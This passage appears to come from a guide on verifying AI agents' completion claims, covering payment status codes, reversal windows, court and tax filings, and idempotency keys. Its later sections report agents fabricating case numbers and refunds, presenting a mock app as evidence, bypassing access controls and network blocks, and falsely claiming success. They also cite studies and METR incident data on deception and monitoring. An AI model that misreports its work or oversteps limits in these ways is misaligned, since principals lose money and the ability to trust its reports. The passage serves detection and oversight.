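The parties can change most of these default rules by agreement. UNCITRAL also notes that a later convention on electronic communications amended parts of the Model Law. Checking a real case therefore means reading the contract and the national statute, with the Model Law as a guide to what they are likely to contain.

### Why "accepted" is the most misleading status

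"Received" is hard to misunderstand, and people who read "completed" at least tend to ask what has been completed. "Accepted" causes more trouble because institutions use it at almost every stage. It can mean that:

- the format is valid, as when a 999 reports a file as accepted;
- the institution has admitted the submission for review, as with a claim that has entered adjudication;
- the other party has agreed, as when a supplier accepts an offer;
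- someone with authority has approved the request, as when a funder accepts a grant application.

Suppose an agent uploads a grant application and the funder's website shows "accepted" because the PDF is within the page limit. The agent correctly repeats the word to the researcher, and she believes she has the money. A screenshot of the page would have misled her just as badly. She needed to know which check the application had passed and who, if anyone, had made the decision.

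People also over-read statuses that record a real decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives the examples of "accepted" being taken to mean "true" and "released" being taken to mean "cleared for any use". Organisations often keep the evidence used in a decision and the resulting status, but not a record of how the evidence led to the status, so a later reader can't tell what the status was meant to cover.

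### What a status record needs before others can rely on it

Brandes calls the record of a decision sufficient if it meets two conditions. What it states about the decision must be true. And a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the status, see its limits, repeat the reasoning (or see why that is impossible) and challenge the result. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions that a record should answer:

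1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
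10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

The argument for each question is that leaving it unanswered defeats at least one of the uses. In one of Brandes's invented cases, a marketing team asks to publish a photograph on its own website and in paid social media. The reviewer grants part of the request, and the status is "released with restrictions". The release covers the unaltered image on one web page, in three countries, for six months, and it lapses if the photographer's licence or the model's consent ends. An agent that saw only the word "released" could easily put the picture in an advertisement. The answers to questions 6, 7 and 8 would prevent this. These three questions are probably the most valuable of the ten for anyone who relies on a status that someone else assigned.

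Brandes considers an ordinary event log sufficient for a status if nothing was in dispute and no one exercised judgment. An approval, a classification or a finding of eligibility usually needs a section on how to appeal it, unlike a credit on a bank statement.

Brandes then tested how much of this a computer can check, using a data format for decision records that Brandes had written earlier. The format has a schema, which specifies the fields a record must contain and the type of value that goes in each. Originally, the only test was to check a record against this schema, but Brandes defined three more. One checks for the fields that a particular domain requires, another for blank answers, and the third for inconsistencies, such as evidence dated after the decision or a record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

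To see what each test detects, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with a single defect. The results by type of defect were as follows.

| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the schema | Rejected by the four tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required top-level field is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions is blank | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field that the domain requires is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
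| Two parts of the record are inconsistent | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The perfect score in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person wrote the records, the tests and the defects. Brandes acknowledges that the pattern follows from the design and can't be read as a detection rate for real records. The records that wrongly passed are more informative, because one example is enough to show that a test has a gap. The schema accepted a record that left blank every field for answering the ten questions. The format's own sample records passed all four tests, although those for five unrelated domains contained the same boilerplate about how to challenge a decision.

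The most important example is a false record. In the original, two annotators voted one way on whether to label an item in a dataset as a medical device, while a third annotator and a model's suggested label went the other way. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone agreed, and removed the remark about remaining uncertainty. The false record was specific and consistent, and it passed every test. A better test of the same kind would not help, for the same reason that no test of the recordings could tell the three companies' payments apart. Someone could discover the falsification by comparing the record with the annotation platform's log, which the person who decided on the label did not write.

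Brandes constructed a truthful record of a bad decision. In it, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that applied only after enrolment had begun, although the listed evidence showed that the study started after the change. This record also passed all four tests, but a reader who applies the rule to the evidence gets a different result, and the record includes instructions for objecting. A sufficient record can't guarantee a correct decision, but someone who was not there can use it to find the mistake.

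Real records contained less information than the format allowed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and they submit these statements to a public database. Brandes found that the database's format covers four of the ten questions in full and two in part. In a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, none indicated how to repeat the decision or where to challenge it. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty", which passes a check for blank fields.

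The sample is small, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. The missing directions for a challenge may appear in the statements sent to users, where the Act requires platforms to include them, but Brandes did not examine those. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better use of a record that answers all ten questions.

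### Mapping an unfamiliar system's status words

An agent will often use a system whose status labels are unfamiliar to the company, such as a customer's invoice portal that shows "submitted", "accepted", "scheduled" and "closed". The company can work out what each status establishes as follows.

1. Write down the effect that the principal wants, such as "the money for this invoice is in our account". A status is a completion signal only in relation to that effect.
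2. Get the full list of statuses from the system's documentation. The screens that the agent happened to see may not include the ones for failure.
3. For each status, find out who sets it, what they have checked by then, and whether it covers a whole file, a single item or a single recipient.
4. Find out which statuses can follow it. If "rejected" can come after "accepted", then "accepted" doesn't mean approval. If "closed" can follow either a payment or a cancellation, it isn't evidence of payment.
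5. Where the documentation is silent, assume the weakest meaning that fits. If the operator of the system offers a test environment, the company can submit an invoice with a purchase order number that doesn't exist and watch how far it gets. If the portal marks it "accepted", the word probably refers to the format, provided the test environment applies the same checks as the live one.
6. Identify where the completion signal will come from. It is often a different system, here the company's own bank.

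Some statuses fit none of the three signals neatly, and they call for different responses.

| Status | What it usually establishes | What it leaves open | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The submission arrived and failed a check or a review | Which stage refused it, and whether the refusal covers everything in it | Find the reason, and resubmit only if the rules allow it |
| Pending | The submission arrived, and no outcome exists yet | Whether the institution is working on it or waiting for someone else to act | Find out whose turn it is and set a date to look again |
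| Timed out | No answer came within the time allowed | Whether the request arrived, and whether it took effect | Look the request up by its reference before sending it again |
| Partly completed | Some items have taken effect | Which ones, and what will happen to the rest | Match the result item by item, and resend only what failed |

A rejection is more informative if it shows whether trying again makes sense, as SMTP's reply codes do. Codes that begin with 4 mean the same request might succeed later, and codes that begin with 5 mean the sender shouldn't repeat it unchanged. If the receiving server sends either kind of reply after the text of a message, it must not try to deliver that message, so the sender remains responsible for it. An agent that assumes the receiving server will resolve a temporary failure may leave a message that nobody is trying to deliver.

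An action can be reported as "pending" even when the principal could end the delay. The payment was pending at the bank, but the bank could not proceed until the finance director, who was on leave, approved it. How long to wait in such cases depends on the kind of act.

Timeouts are the most dangerous, because an agent can easily read one as a failure. The sender can't tell a request that never arrived from one that succeeded but whose reply got lost. In HTTP, an intermediate server returns a 504 code when the server behind it takes too long to answer, but the code doesn't show whether that server did what the request asked. SMTP also has this problem. If the final reply is slow, the sending program may give up and send the message again, so Klensin requires receiving servers to keep the delay as short as they can.

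A duplicate purchase order may be binding. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, the recipient may treat each message as a separate one, unless it knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the message was a duplicate. An agent that resends an order for 100 chairs after a timeout may therefore have ordered 200. The usual precaution is to give each order a unique reference before sending it and to use the same reference on every retry. The supplier's system can then recognise the duplicate, and a supplier that ships both orders anyway will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

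Partial completion is easy to miss when the system reports one status for many items. A 250 reply can cover an email that reaches only four of its five recipients, and a single remittance can show some of a clinic's claims as paid and others as denied. The agent needs one result for each item it sent. If the clinic sent fifty-one claims and finds outcomes for only fifty, it should trace the missing one by its claim number before anyone bills it again.

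## How long to wait before treating a payment or filing as done

An expected outcome may be missing because something went wrong or because the checker looked too early. A completion signal may not be final either, because banks can return payments days after they settle. For each action, the checker needs to know when the effect should appear and when it can no longer be undone by ordinary means.

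### From the bank's receipt to the supplier's account

Many banks report a payment's progress with four-letter codes from ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. The definitions below come from SWIFT's *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* (2020) and Aritma's *Payment Statuses*, a list for software developers.

| Code | What the bank reports | Does the supplier have the money? |
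|---|---|---|
| RCVD | It has received the instruction | No |
| ACTC | The instruction has passed authentication and checks of its format and content | No |
| ACSP | All earlier checks have succeeded, and the bank has accepted the payment for execution | Not yet |
| ACSC | Settlement on the debtor's (payer's) account is complete | Not necessarily |
| ACCC | Settlement on the creditor's (payee's) account is complete | Yes |
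| RJCT | It has rejected the instruction | No |

The bank's message "we received your order at 15:02" corresponds to the code RCVD. An order can stay at the next code, ACTC, for days even when nothing is wrong. Rabobank's *Statuses of Business Direct Debit* labels ACTC "Awaiting authorisation" for one Rabobank service, which also describes the order that waited for the finance director.

ACSC is the easiest code to misread. Aritma's list and Rabobank's *Transaction status of payment initiation* both give ACSC and ACCC the same long name, "AcceptedSettlementCompleted". An agent that stores only the name can't tell whether the money has left the company or reached the supplier. According to the developer guide *ISO 20022 payment status codes*, the payer's bank sends ACSC before it executes the payment. Accounting software can add to the confusion. Oracle's *ISO 20022 Payment Status Reports*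 lists ACSP among its "success statuses", although the supplier has received nothing at that point.

However, ACCC may never appear. Volt's *Bank response codes* warns that some banks stop reporting at an intermediate status while they continue to process the payment. An agent that requires ACCC could wait indefinitely even if the money arrived on time. The company should ask its bank which code it sends last, and get confirmation from the supplier if that code is ACSC. It should also use the current definitions, since ISO 20022's *External code sets* are updated quarterly.

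### How long the money can come back

An instant credit transfer requires only a short wait. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, banks have ten seconds to make the money available to the payee, at any hour, and the payer's bank must tell the payer whether it arrived. A payer who has made a mistake can ask for the money back, but the payee usually has to agree.

ACH, the US network for batched bank transfers, is slower. A company can use it to push money to a supplier (a credit) or pull money from a customer (a debit), and the receiving bank can return either, for example because the account doesn't exist. Under the standard deadline in the 2023 manual *Customer Service / Operations Procedures*, the return must be available to the sending bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. A supplier payment that settles on a Friday can therefore come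 back as late as Tuesday morning.

If a payment has not been returned by Monday, that is only weak evidence that it won't be. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, reports in its *Request for Comment* that banks make little use of the same-day windows for sending returns. It proposes shortening the deadline to one banking day for returns that software can decide without human review, but the change would not take effect before September 2028.

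Debits that a consumer did not authorize can be returned for much longer. Suppose a gym's agent collects an unauthorized membership fee, and the debit settles on 2 March 2026. Under Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims*, the return must reach the gym's bank by the opening of business on the banking day after the 60th calendar day following settlement, which is Monday 4 May. The consumer has the same right even if the gym codes the debit as a corporate payment, as long as it posts to a personal account.

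The customer's bank may still have a claim against the gym's bank after that. Nacha's *Limitation of Warranty Claims* (2021) limits these claims to one year from settlement for business accounts and generally two years for consumer accounts. For consumer accounts, claims for the first 95 days of unauthorized payments are always covered.

A card payment starts with authorization, when the card issuer approves the amount and usually places a hold on it, but the merchant has not yet been paid. At capture, the merchant claims the amount, and settlement normally follows within days. If an agent's log shows only an authorization for a hotel bill, the hold may expire and leave the bill unpaid. Even after settlement, the cardholder can dispute the payment and ask the issuer for a chargeback, which reverses it. Visa and Mastercard allow around 120 days for many kinds of dispute, sometimes counted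 from a later event such as the expected delivery date. The exact limit is in the network's current rules for that type of dispute.

### When a payment is final in law

Settlement finality mainly protects transfers between banks. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 prevents a participant's insolvency from undoing orders that had already entered a designated payment system. The system's rules must also set a moment after which no participant or third party can revoke an order. Without this protection, a liquidator might reclaim a payment that other banks had already relied on to make their own payments.

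Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, is the main source of rules on credit transfers in the United States. Once the payee's bank has accepted a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if that bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it. Even then, the order must have been unauthorized or the result of a particular kind of mistake, such as sending a duplicate, paying the wrong person or paying too much.

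Whether a payment is final doesn't depend on whether the payee was entitled to the money. A company that pays a forged invoice can sue the fraudster, but if it wins, the money comes back as a new payment. None of the ISO 20022 codes above means "final". ACCC means that the payee's account has been credited, but the checker has to consult the payment system's rules to learn whether anyone can still reverse the credit.

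### A court document and the date that counts

A clerk may take days to review an electronic filing, so the filer may learn of a rejection only after the deadline. Much can depend on which timestamp is used, as in *Gharraee v. Trader Joe's Co* (2026), a California case about an award of roughly $10.8 million. Trader Joe's had until Tuesday 20 January 2026 to file a notice of appeal.

- On 20 January at 5:29 pm, its lawyers submitted the notice electronically and received an email confirming that it was awaiting a clerk's review.
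- On 22 January at about 3 pm, the e-filing provider reported a rejection: "APPEAL DOCUMENTS CANNOT BE E-FILED".
- On 17 February, after several more attempts, the court filed what appears to be the same document.
- On 24 August, the Court of Appeal ruled that the filing date was 20 January.

Under the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a document that a court receives electronically before midnight on a court day counts as filed that day. The filer should first get a confirmation of receipt with the date and time, and later either a confirmation of filing or a rejection with reasons. The clerk had refused the notice of appeal under a local rule against e-filing appeals. The Court of Appeal held that rule invalid and added that breaking a local rule would not have justified refusing a notice that met the state's requirements. A checker who looked only at the clerk's filing date would have reported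 the appeal as four weeks late.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Dobarro v. Kim* (2025), an employer's filing service submitted an appeal electronically on the last permitted day. The clerk rejected it the next day, and the service filed it in person within hours. The employer still lost his appeal for being one day late. He had conceded that he missed the deadline, so the court held only that nothing extended it, and didn't decide whether the electronic receipt could have made the appeal timely. An agent should therefore keep every receipt and file early enough to refile on time after at least one rejection.

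The receipt that counts also varies by state. Under the rules on *Filing and Processing*, Georgia courts presume that a document is filed once the e-filing provider receives it. California's statute refers to receipt by the court, although the provider also sends a confirmation. Neither state presumes that a document was filed if no confirmation arrives. In California's appellate courts, Rule 8.77, *Actions by court on receipt of electronically submitted document*, makes the filer responsible for checking.

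The agent's own log can help establish the filing date when a court's system fails. Under Rule 2.259, *Actions by court on receipt of electronic filing*, a California trial court must treat a document as filed on the day the filer tried to submit it, if the filer can prove the attempt and a technical problem with the court's system prevented the filing. This does not apply to complaints or other documents that start a case.

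After a document or case is filed, the court dockets it by entering it in the court's register. In a notice, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, tells a party that the clerk's office has received its appeal and assigned a docket number, and asks the party to check the details on the docket. A checker can use the number to look up the case without the agent's help. The number doesn't establish that the appeal was on time. The court may decide that months later, as it did for Trader Joe's.

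### A US tax return after "accepted"

Publication 1345 is the handbook of the IRS, the US tax agency, for companies that file individual returns electronically. It allows the company that sends a return, called a transmitter, to give it an electronic postmark showing when the return reached the transmitter's computer. If the postmark is on or before the deadline, the IRS treats the return as timely even if the agency receives it later, provided the taxpayer has met the signing requirements.

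The postmark uses the transmitter's time zone, but the deadline depends on the taxpayer's. Suppose an agent files a New Yorker's return on the due date, 15 April 2026, through a transmitter in California. A postmark of 8:30 pm is on time, because it is 11:30 pm in New York. A postmark of 9:30 pm is too late, because it is already 16 April there, and the filing date is then the day the IRS receives the return.

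The transmitter must collect the IRS's acknowledgment within two workdays of sending the return, and must contact the agency if no acceptance has arrived by then. The IRS considers a return filed only if it has accepted the return and the taxpayer has signed it. If the New Yorker submits on time and the IRS rejects the return on 17 April, the taxpayer can still meet the deadline by correcting and resubmitting it electronically by 20 April, the fifth calendar day after the due date. The deadline for a paper return is the later of the due date and ten calendar days after the rejection notice, which in this case is 27 April. An agent should follow the IRS's current handbook, because a web search may turn up a longer period. For example, the University of Illinois Tax School's *How to Correct Rejected E-filed Tax Returns* gives ten days for electronic correction of the same family of returns.

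A rejection can also be the agency's mistake. Surefire Tax Software's *IRS Notice* (2026) relays a warning that the IRS had wrongly rejected a small number of returns on 22 and 23 January because of a temporary processing fault. The IRS also blocks a state return if it is linked to a federal return that the IRS has not accepted, and the state never learns that anyone tried to file it.

Acceptance completes the filing, but the refund takes longer. The IRS's online tracker moves from "Return Received" to "Refund Approved" and then "Refund Sent". IRS guidance for staff allows three weeks for the refund on an e-filed return, and says staff can start looking for a missing direct deposit after the 21st day. The refund may be smaller than expected, because the government can deduct overdue taxes and certain other debts.

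### When to check, and what to report in the meantime

These timelines suggest checking once when the effect should have appeared and again when the main period for reversing it has ended. Between the two checks, the agent should report the action as "completed, still reversible" and give the date the period ends. If the first check finds no result, the agent should report "outcome unknown".

| Act | First check | Second check | What may still happen |
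|---|---|---|---|
| Instant transfer to a supplier | Within a minute | Next bank statement | The supplier agrees to a refund, or a court orders repayment |
| ACH credit to a supplier | Settlement date | After the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement | A dispute over a mistaken or unauthorized payment |
| ACH debit from a consumer | Settlement date | After the opening of business on the banking day following the 60th calendar day | A warranty claim between the banks |
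| Card payment from a customer | Settlement after capture | When the network's dispute period ends, often around 120 days | A late dispute under special rules, or a lawsuit |
| Court document | When the court confirms or rejects the filing | When the other side's time to object has passed | A ruling that the document was late or defective |
| Tax return | Within two workdays of sending | After 21 days, if a refund is due | An audit or an amended return |

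Few shops could wait 120 days before shipping an order. The second check keeps the books accurate, and the shop can act before then if it is willing to bear the loss from a reversal. It might ship a $40 lamp as soon as the card network settles the payment, whereas someone selling a house would normally want an irreversible payment.

### When a delay looks like a failure

An agent that doesn't wait long enough can make the opposite error, deciding that an act failed and repeating it. In *Filing Status Inconsistency* (2026), a thread on a tax software forum, a taxpayer received an "accepted" email on the day of filing. Two weeks later, the IRS website still showed "Not Processed", and the software offered to file the return again. Another user replied that the IRS already had the return and that a second electronic filing would not go through. A bank may not block a duplicate payment to a supplier.

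In one condition of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by AI agents, the agents received written rules for avoiding duplicates. Before repeating an action, an agent had to check whether the first attempt had worked, allowing for any documented delay in the records. If it couldn't confirm that an irreversible action had failed, it had to report the outcome as uncertain or ask a person. In the study's Weibo tool, a new post could take three minutes to appear in the list of posts, so an agent that checked after one minute could wrongly conclude that the post had never been published.

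An idempotency key identifies a web request, much as a unique reference identifies a purchase order. If a retry carries the same key, a service that supports keys doesn't perform the action again. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), still a draft, proposes a standard way to send one. Among the platforms in the study's tools, only Mastodon honoured the keys. The tool for X also couldn't list recent posts, so it gave the agent no way to rule out a duplicate after a timeout.

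How the agent creates the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this formula:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the request's content, and the timestamp bucket is the block of time in which the agent makes the request. If each block lasts an hour, an agent that pays at 15:58 and recomputes the key for a retry at 16:01 gets a different key, so the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. Two genuine orders for the same amount in the same block would share a key, and the bank would drop the second. The agent can avoid both problems by including the invoice number in the payload, leaving out the time, and saving the key before the first attempt. A replacement agent that takes over the task also needs the saved key, because its own agent_id would produce a different one.

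Keys also expire, by default after 24 hours in the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes. Until then, a service that receives a repeated key returns its first result instead of acting again. If an agent sends a payment on Friday and retries it on Monday, the payment could go through twice. Even before the key expires, the stored reply may still read "accepted" after the bank has rejected the payment, so the agent needs to check the payment's status separately.

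If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can still look up the first attempt by its reference before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls* acknowledges that this leaves a small gap, because two attempts running at the same time can each find nothing and then both succeed. If the supplier does receive two payments, the company should contact its bank immediately. A duplicate is grounds for cancellation under Article 4A, but the supplier's bank may refuse, and the company would then have to ask the supplier for a refund.

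## How agents misread, invent and misreport confirmations

The precautions against duplicates rely on the agent to read each status correctly and pass it on. The principal often learns the outcome only from a sentence such as "I have paid the supplier, reference 48213". The agent may have misread a real reply from the bank, or it may have made up the reference. Even if the sentence is true, it may omit that the agent switched off a security check to get the payment through.

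A reviewer can catch a misreading by comparing the agent's sentence with the reply it received, and an invented reference by finding that no reply contains it. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to read the rest of the transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

### Misreading a real reply

Many agents work by running commands on a computer's command line. Each command returns a number called an exit status, and by convention 0 means success. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. Each ran with its input closed, so it received no answer and fell back on its default. Eighteen (11.5%) returned 0 without performing the requested action. One deletion command, for example, left every file in place. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for.

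An agent that reads an exit code of 0 as "done" is following the usual convention, but that convention relies on a person watching the screen who would notice an unanswered question. Agents run commands through a harness, the software that executes them and returns the results. Seven of the eight harnesses that Yang and colleagues tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

If the input stays open instead, the program usually waits until the harness's time limit, and the agent has to guess whether a slow command is working or stuck. In one test, a database script prompted for confirmation when the agent had already queued its next command, a harmless instruction to move to another folder. The harness typed that command into the script, which accepted it as confirmation and rebuilt the database, although the agent had not seen the prompt.

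Yang and colleagues then built a tool that tells the agent when a program is waiting for input. They tried it on 15 tasks in which the program asked a question before carrying out the requested action, with five open-weight models and three attempts at each task. With the input closed, the agents falsely claimed success in 34 of the 225 runs. With the tool, they did so in 9. The models were older, such as Llama-3.1-70B, but both conditions used the same ones, so most of the false claims depended on what the agent could see.

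Web pages can also mislead an agent. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to analyse a data file at an address that returned a "not found" error. The agent tried a search engine's cached copy and received an ordinary web page with the success code 200. The success code was genuine, but it established only that the server had returned something. The agent forced the page's source code into a table, saved it as a data file and reported findings from it.

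Agents can make a similar mistake with a confirmation screen. After the payment form, banks often show a page that repeats the amount and the account number under a heading like "Confirm your payment". The order isn't placed until the agent clicks once more. An agent that stops at this page has not made the payment, although a screenshot of the page would look like proof. The company can check whether the payment appears in the bank's list of orders after the agent has left the page.

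### Confirmations that nobody issued

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name so that he could be paid. According to a 2026 report by the broadcaster KIRO 7, he spent days with Meta's customer service chatbot, then asked whether it was really escalating his case. The chatbot said yes, told him a human agent would respond and gave him a case number. Later he asked whether it had claimed to create a ticket just to satisfy him. It answered, "I generated a fake Case ID to play along", and said it hadn't created a ticket.

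The chatbot's confession is no better as evidence than its original claim, because it was a reply to a leading question and chatbots often agree with what a user suggests. Meta's ticket system would show whether the ticket existed, but Meta didn't respond to KIRO 7's three requests for comment. It is plausible that there was no ticket, but the published evidence can't settle the question. Either way, the case number was useless to Fisk Bennett unless he could look it up outside the chat.

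A better-documented case comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. According to the website Claude World, a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it, and its reasoning included the phrase "Every dollar counts".

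*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news article that also cites Andon Labs, says instead that the model told a customer it had already processed a refund. In this version the lie was a false report, whereas in the first it was a promise that Bonnie could have held the business to. The balance of the business's simulated bank account would expose either lie.

When an agent sends a friendly message promising a refund and no money follows, the customer can't tell whether the agent was confused or deceptive. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recalls an earlier trial in which a model also promised refunds that it never processed. That model had offered to meet customers in a blazer and tie, as though it had a body, so confusion is at least as likely an explanation as deliberate deception.

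Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has since confirmed the general finding about Opus 4.6, describing deceptive behaviour by that model and two others. The company reports finding no such instances in Opus 4.8, but a principal shouldn't assume that this will carry over to the next model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that, in a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

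An agent can also fabricate evidence. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which discusses findings by the research organisation METR, mentions an agent that presented a mock app as evidence that it had completed its task. An agent with access to an image generator could easily produce a picture of a till receipt or a bank's transfer page with the right name, date and amount. Even a genuine screenshot may prove little if it comes from a bank's test environment. The most useful part of these images is the transaction reference, because a checker can look it up with the bank or shop that supposedly issued it. The checker should find the issuer's contact details elsewhere, since a forger would choose the ones in the picture.

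### Acts that the final report leaves out

An agent can complete its task, describe the result correctly and fail to mention something else it did on the way. To study this, Jha and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks and ran each agent in an isolated software environment that simulated one of seven errors, including a missing file, a web page that returned "not found" and a file the agent lacked permission to read. No one tried to trick the agents. The researchers call unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error an "accidental meltdown". Examples include searching unrelated folders, getting around access controls and emailing strangers to ask for the missing file.

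Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents' final reports disclosed only 51.1% of these behaviours. Some of the undisclosed behaviours never got beyond a plan, which an agent might reasonably omit, but the reports also left out 41.0% of the behaviours that agents successfully carried out.

The emails are the most relevant to institutional acts, because an email can give notice or accept an offer. The tally for GPT-5 includes 192 instances in which the agent contacted a third party, tried to or planned to, though the study's email tool only simulated sending. A principal who reads "I could not find the file" wouldn't think to ask whether the agent had written to anyone.

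A language model classified the behaviours, and it agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels in a sample of 260. When Jha and colleagues ran the same procedure on 406 successful runs without errors, it flagged three behaviours. The 64.9% figure therefore describes agents that have hit an obstacle and is little guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

An agent may leave a step out of its final report without meaning to hide it, since the report summarises dozens of steps. In one run, an agent got around a network block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory file that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. The case for concealment is stronger when an agent changes its output to avoid suspicion. Secure AI Now describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its confidence interval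 so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight".

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases closer to this deliberate kind. It lists only incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, which excludes honest misreadings. It also leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR (2026) scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

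These counts can't be turned into a rate, because there is no count of the tasks that agents completed without incident. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it discloses rather than how its models behave. A stable count also doesn't mean that no new incidents have occurred. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the figure as 44 after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

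In none of the 44 incidents did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. This is reassuring about those incidents, but an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR itself says that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. (Finding actions that are missing from the logs themselves requires other methods.)

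### How often a claim of success is false

Benchmarks provide the missing denominator because they count every run, including uneventful ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the system they had worked on. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their reports with their transcripts. The table also includes the runs by Yang and colleagues in which the input was closed.

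| Study and task | What the agent's claim was checked against | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | The state of the database | 9,876 runs, 8 model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 616 of 1,730 failures (36%) ended with a claim of success |
| Advani, personal apps | Tests of the apps' data | 1,879 failed runs, 4 older model families, including GPT-4o | 1,425 (76%) carried the status "success" |
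| Yang and colleagues, commands that ask a question | A script that inspects the final state | 225 runs, 5 older open-weight models | 34 (15%) ended with a false claim of success |
| Smyth and colleagues, file review | The agent's transcript | 1,140 runs, 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 409 of 774 incomplete reviews (53%) claimed to be complete |

The first percentage is a share of failures, but a principal who has just read "your refund has been processed" wants to know how often such claims are false. The 616 false claims make up 6% of all customer service runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That rate may be tolerable for a $3.50 refund but is probably too high for a tax return. The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, often after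 reasoning at length about why its action should have worked.

In the customer service test, false claims made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, compared with 45% in the airline tasks. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because just one set of tasks worked this way and it contained only 15 false claims.

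The 76% figure for personal apps covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded the other two, which wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status field contained no information about the outcome.

Smyth and colleagues credited an agent with touching a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 409 reports, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and another 213 reports didn't disclose the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews and never simply omitted the gap, while Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 10% and omitted the gap in 66%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had touched every file. The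 transcript was enough to check these claims because they concerned what the agent had read, but it isn't enough to check a claim about a payment.

Having a second language model read the transcript is a popular safeguard, but it worked poorly in Advani's tests. If people had reviewed 10% of the customer service runs, the best model judge would have directed them to 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies would have directed them to 72%, although half of its alarms were false. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign that the agent had finished. When Yang and colleagues tried the same type of classifier on their command-line tasks, it found only 6 of the 34 false successes at the same 10% review rate. For high-stakes tasks, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

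### Tool receipts signed by the runtime

A company can at least make it harder for an agent to invent a tool result. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, relies on a division of labour found in most agents: the language model only requests a tool call, and a separate program, the runtime, carries it out. In Basu's system, it works as follows:

1. The model asks for a call, such as a search of the user's email.
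2. The runtime makes the call and writes a receipt, which contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the senders' names.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a direct tool result or an inference, with the receipt that supports it.
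5. A checking program looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.

The checker flags a claim if the model reports five emails and the receipt records three. If the model cites a call that never took place, the checker finds no receipt. If Meta's chatbot had run on such a system, it could still have typed a made-up case number, but the checker would have found no call that created a ticket.

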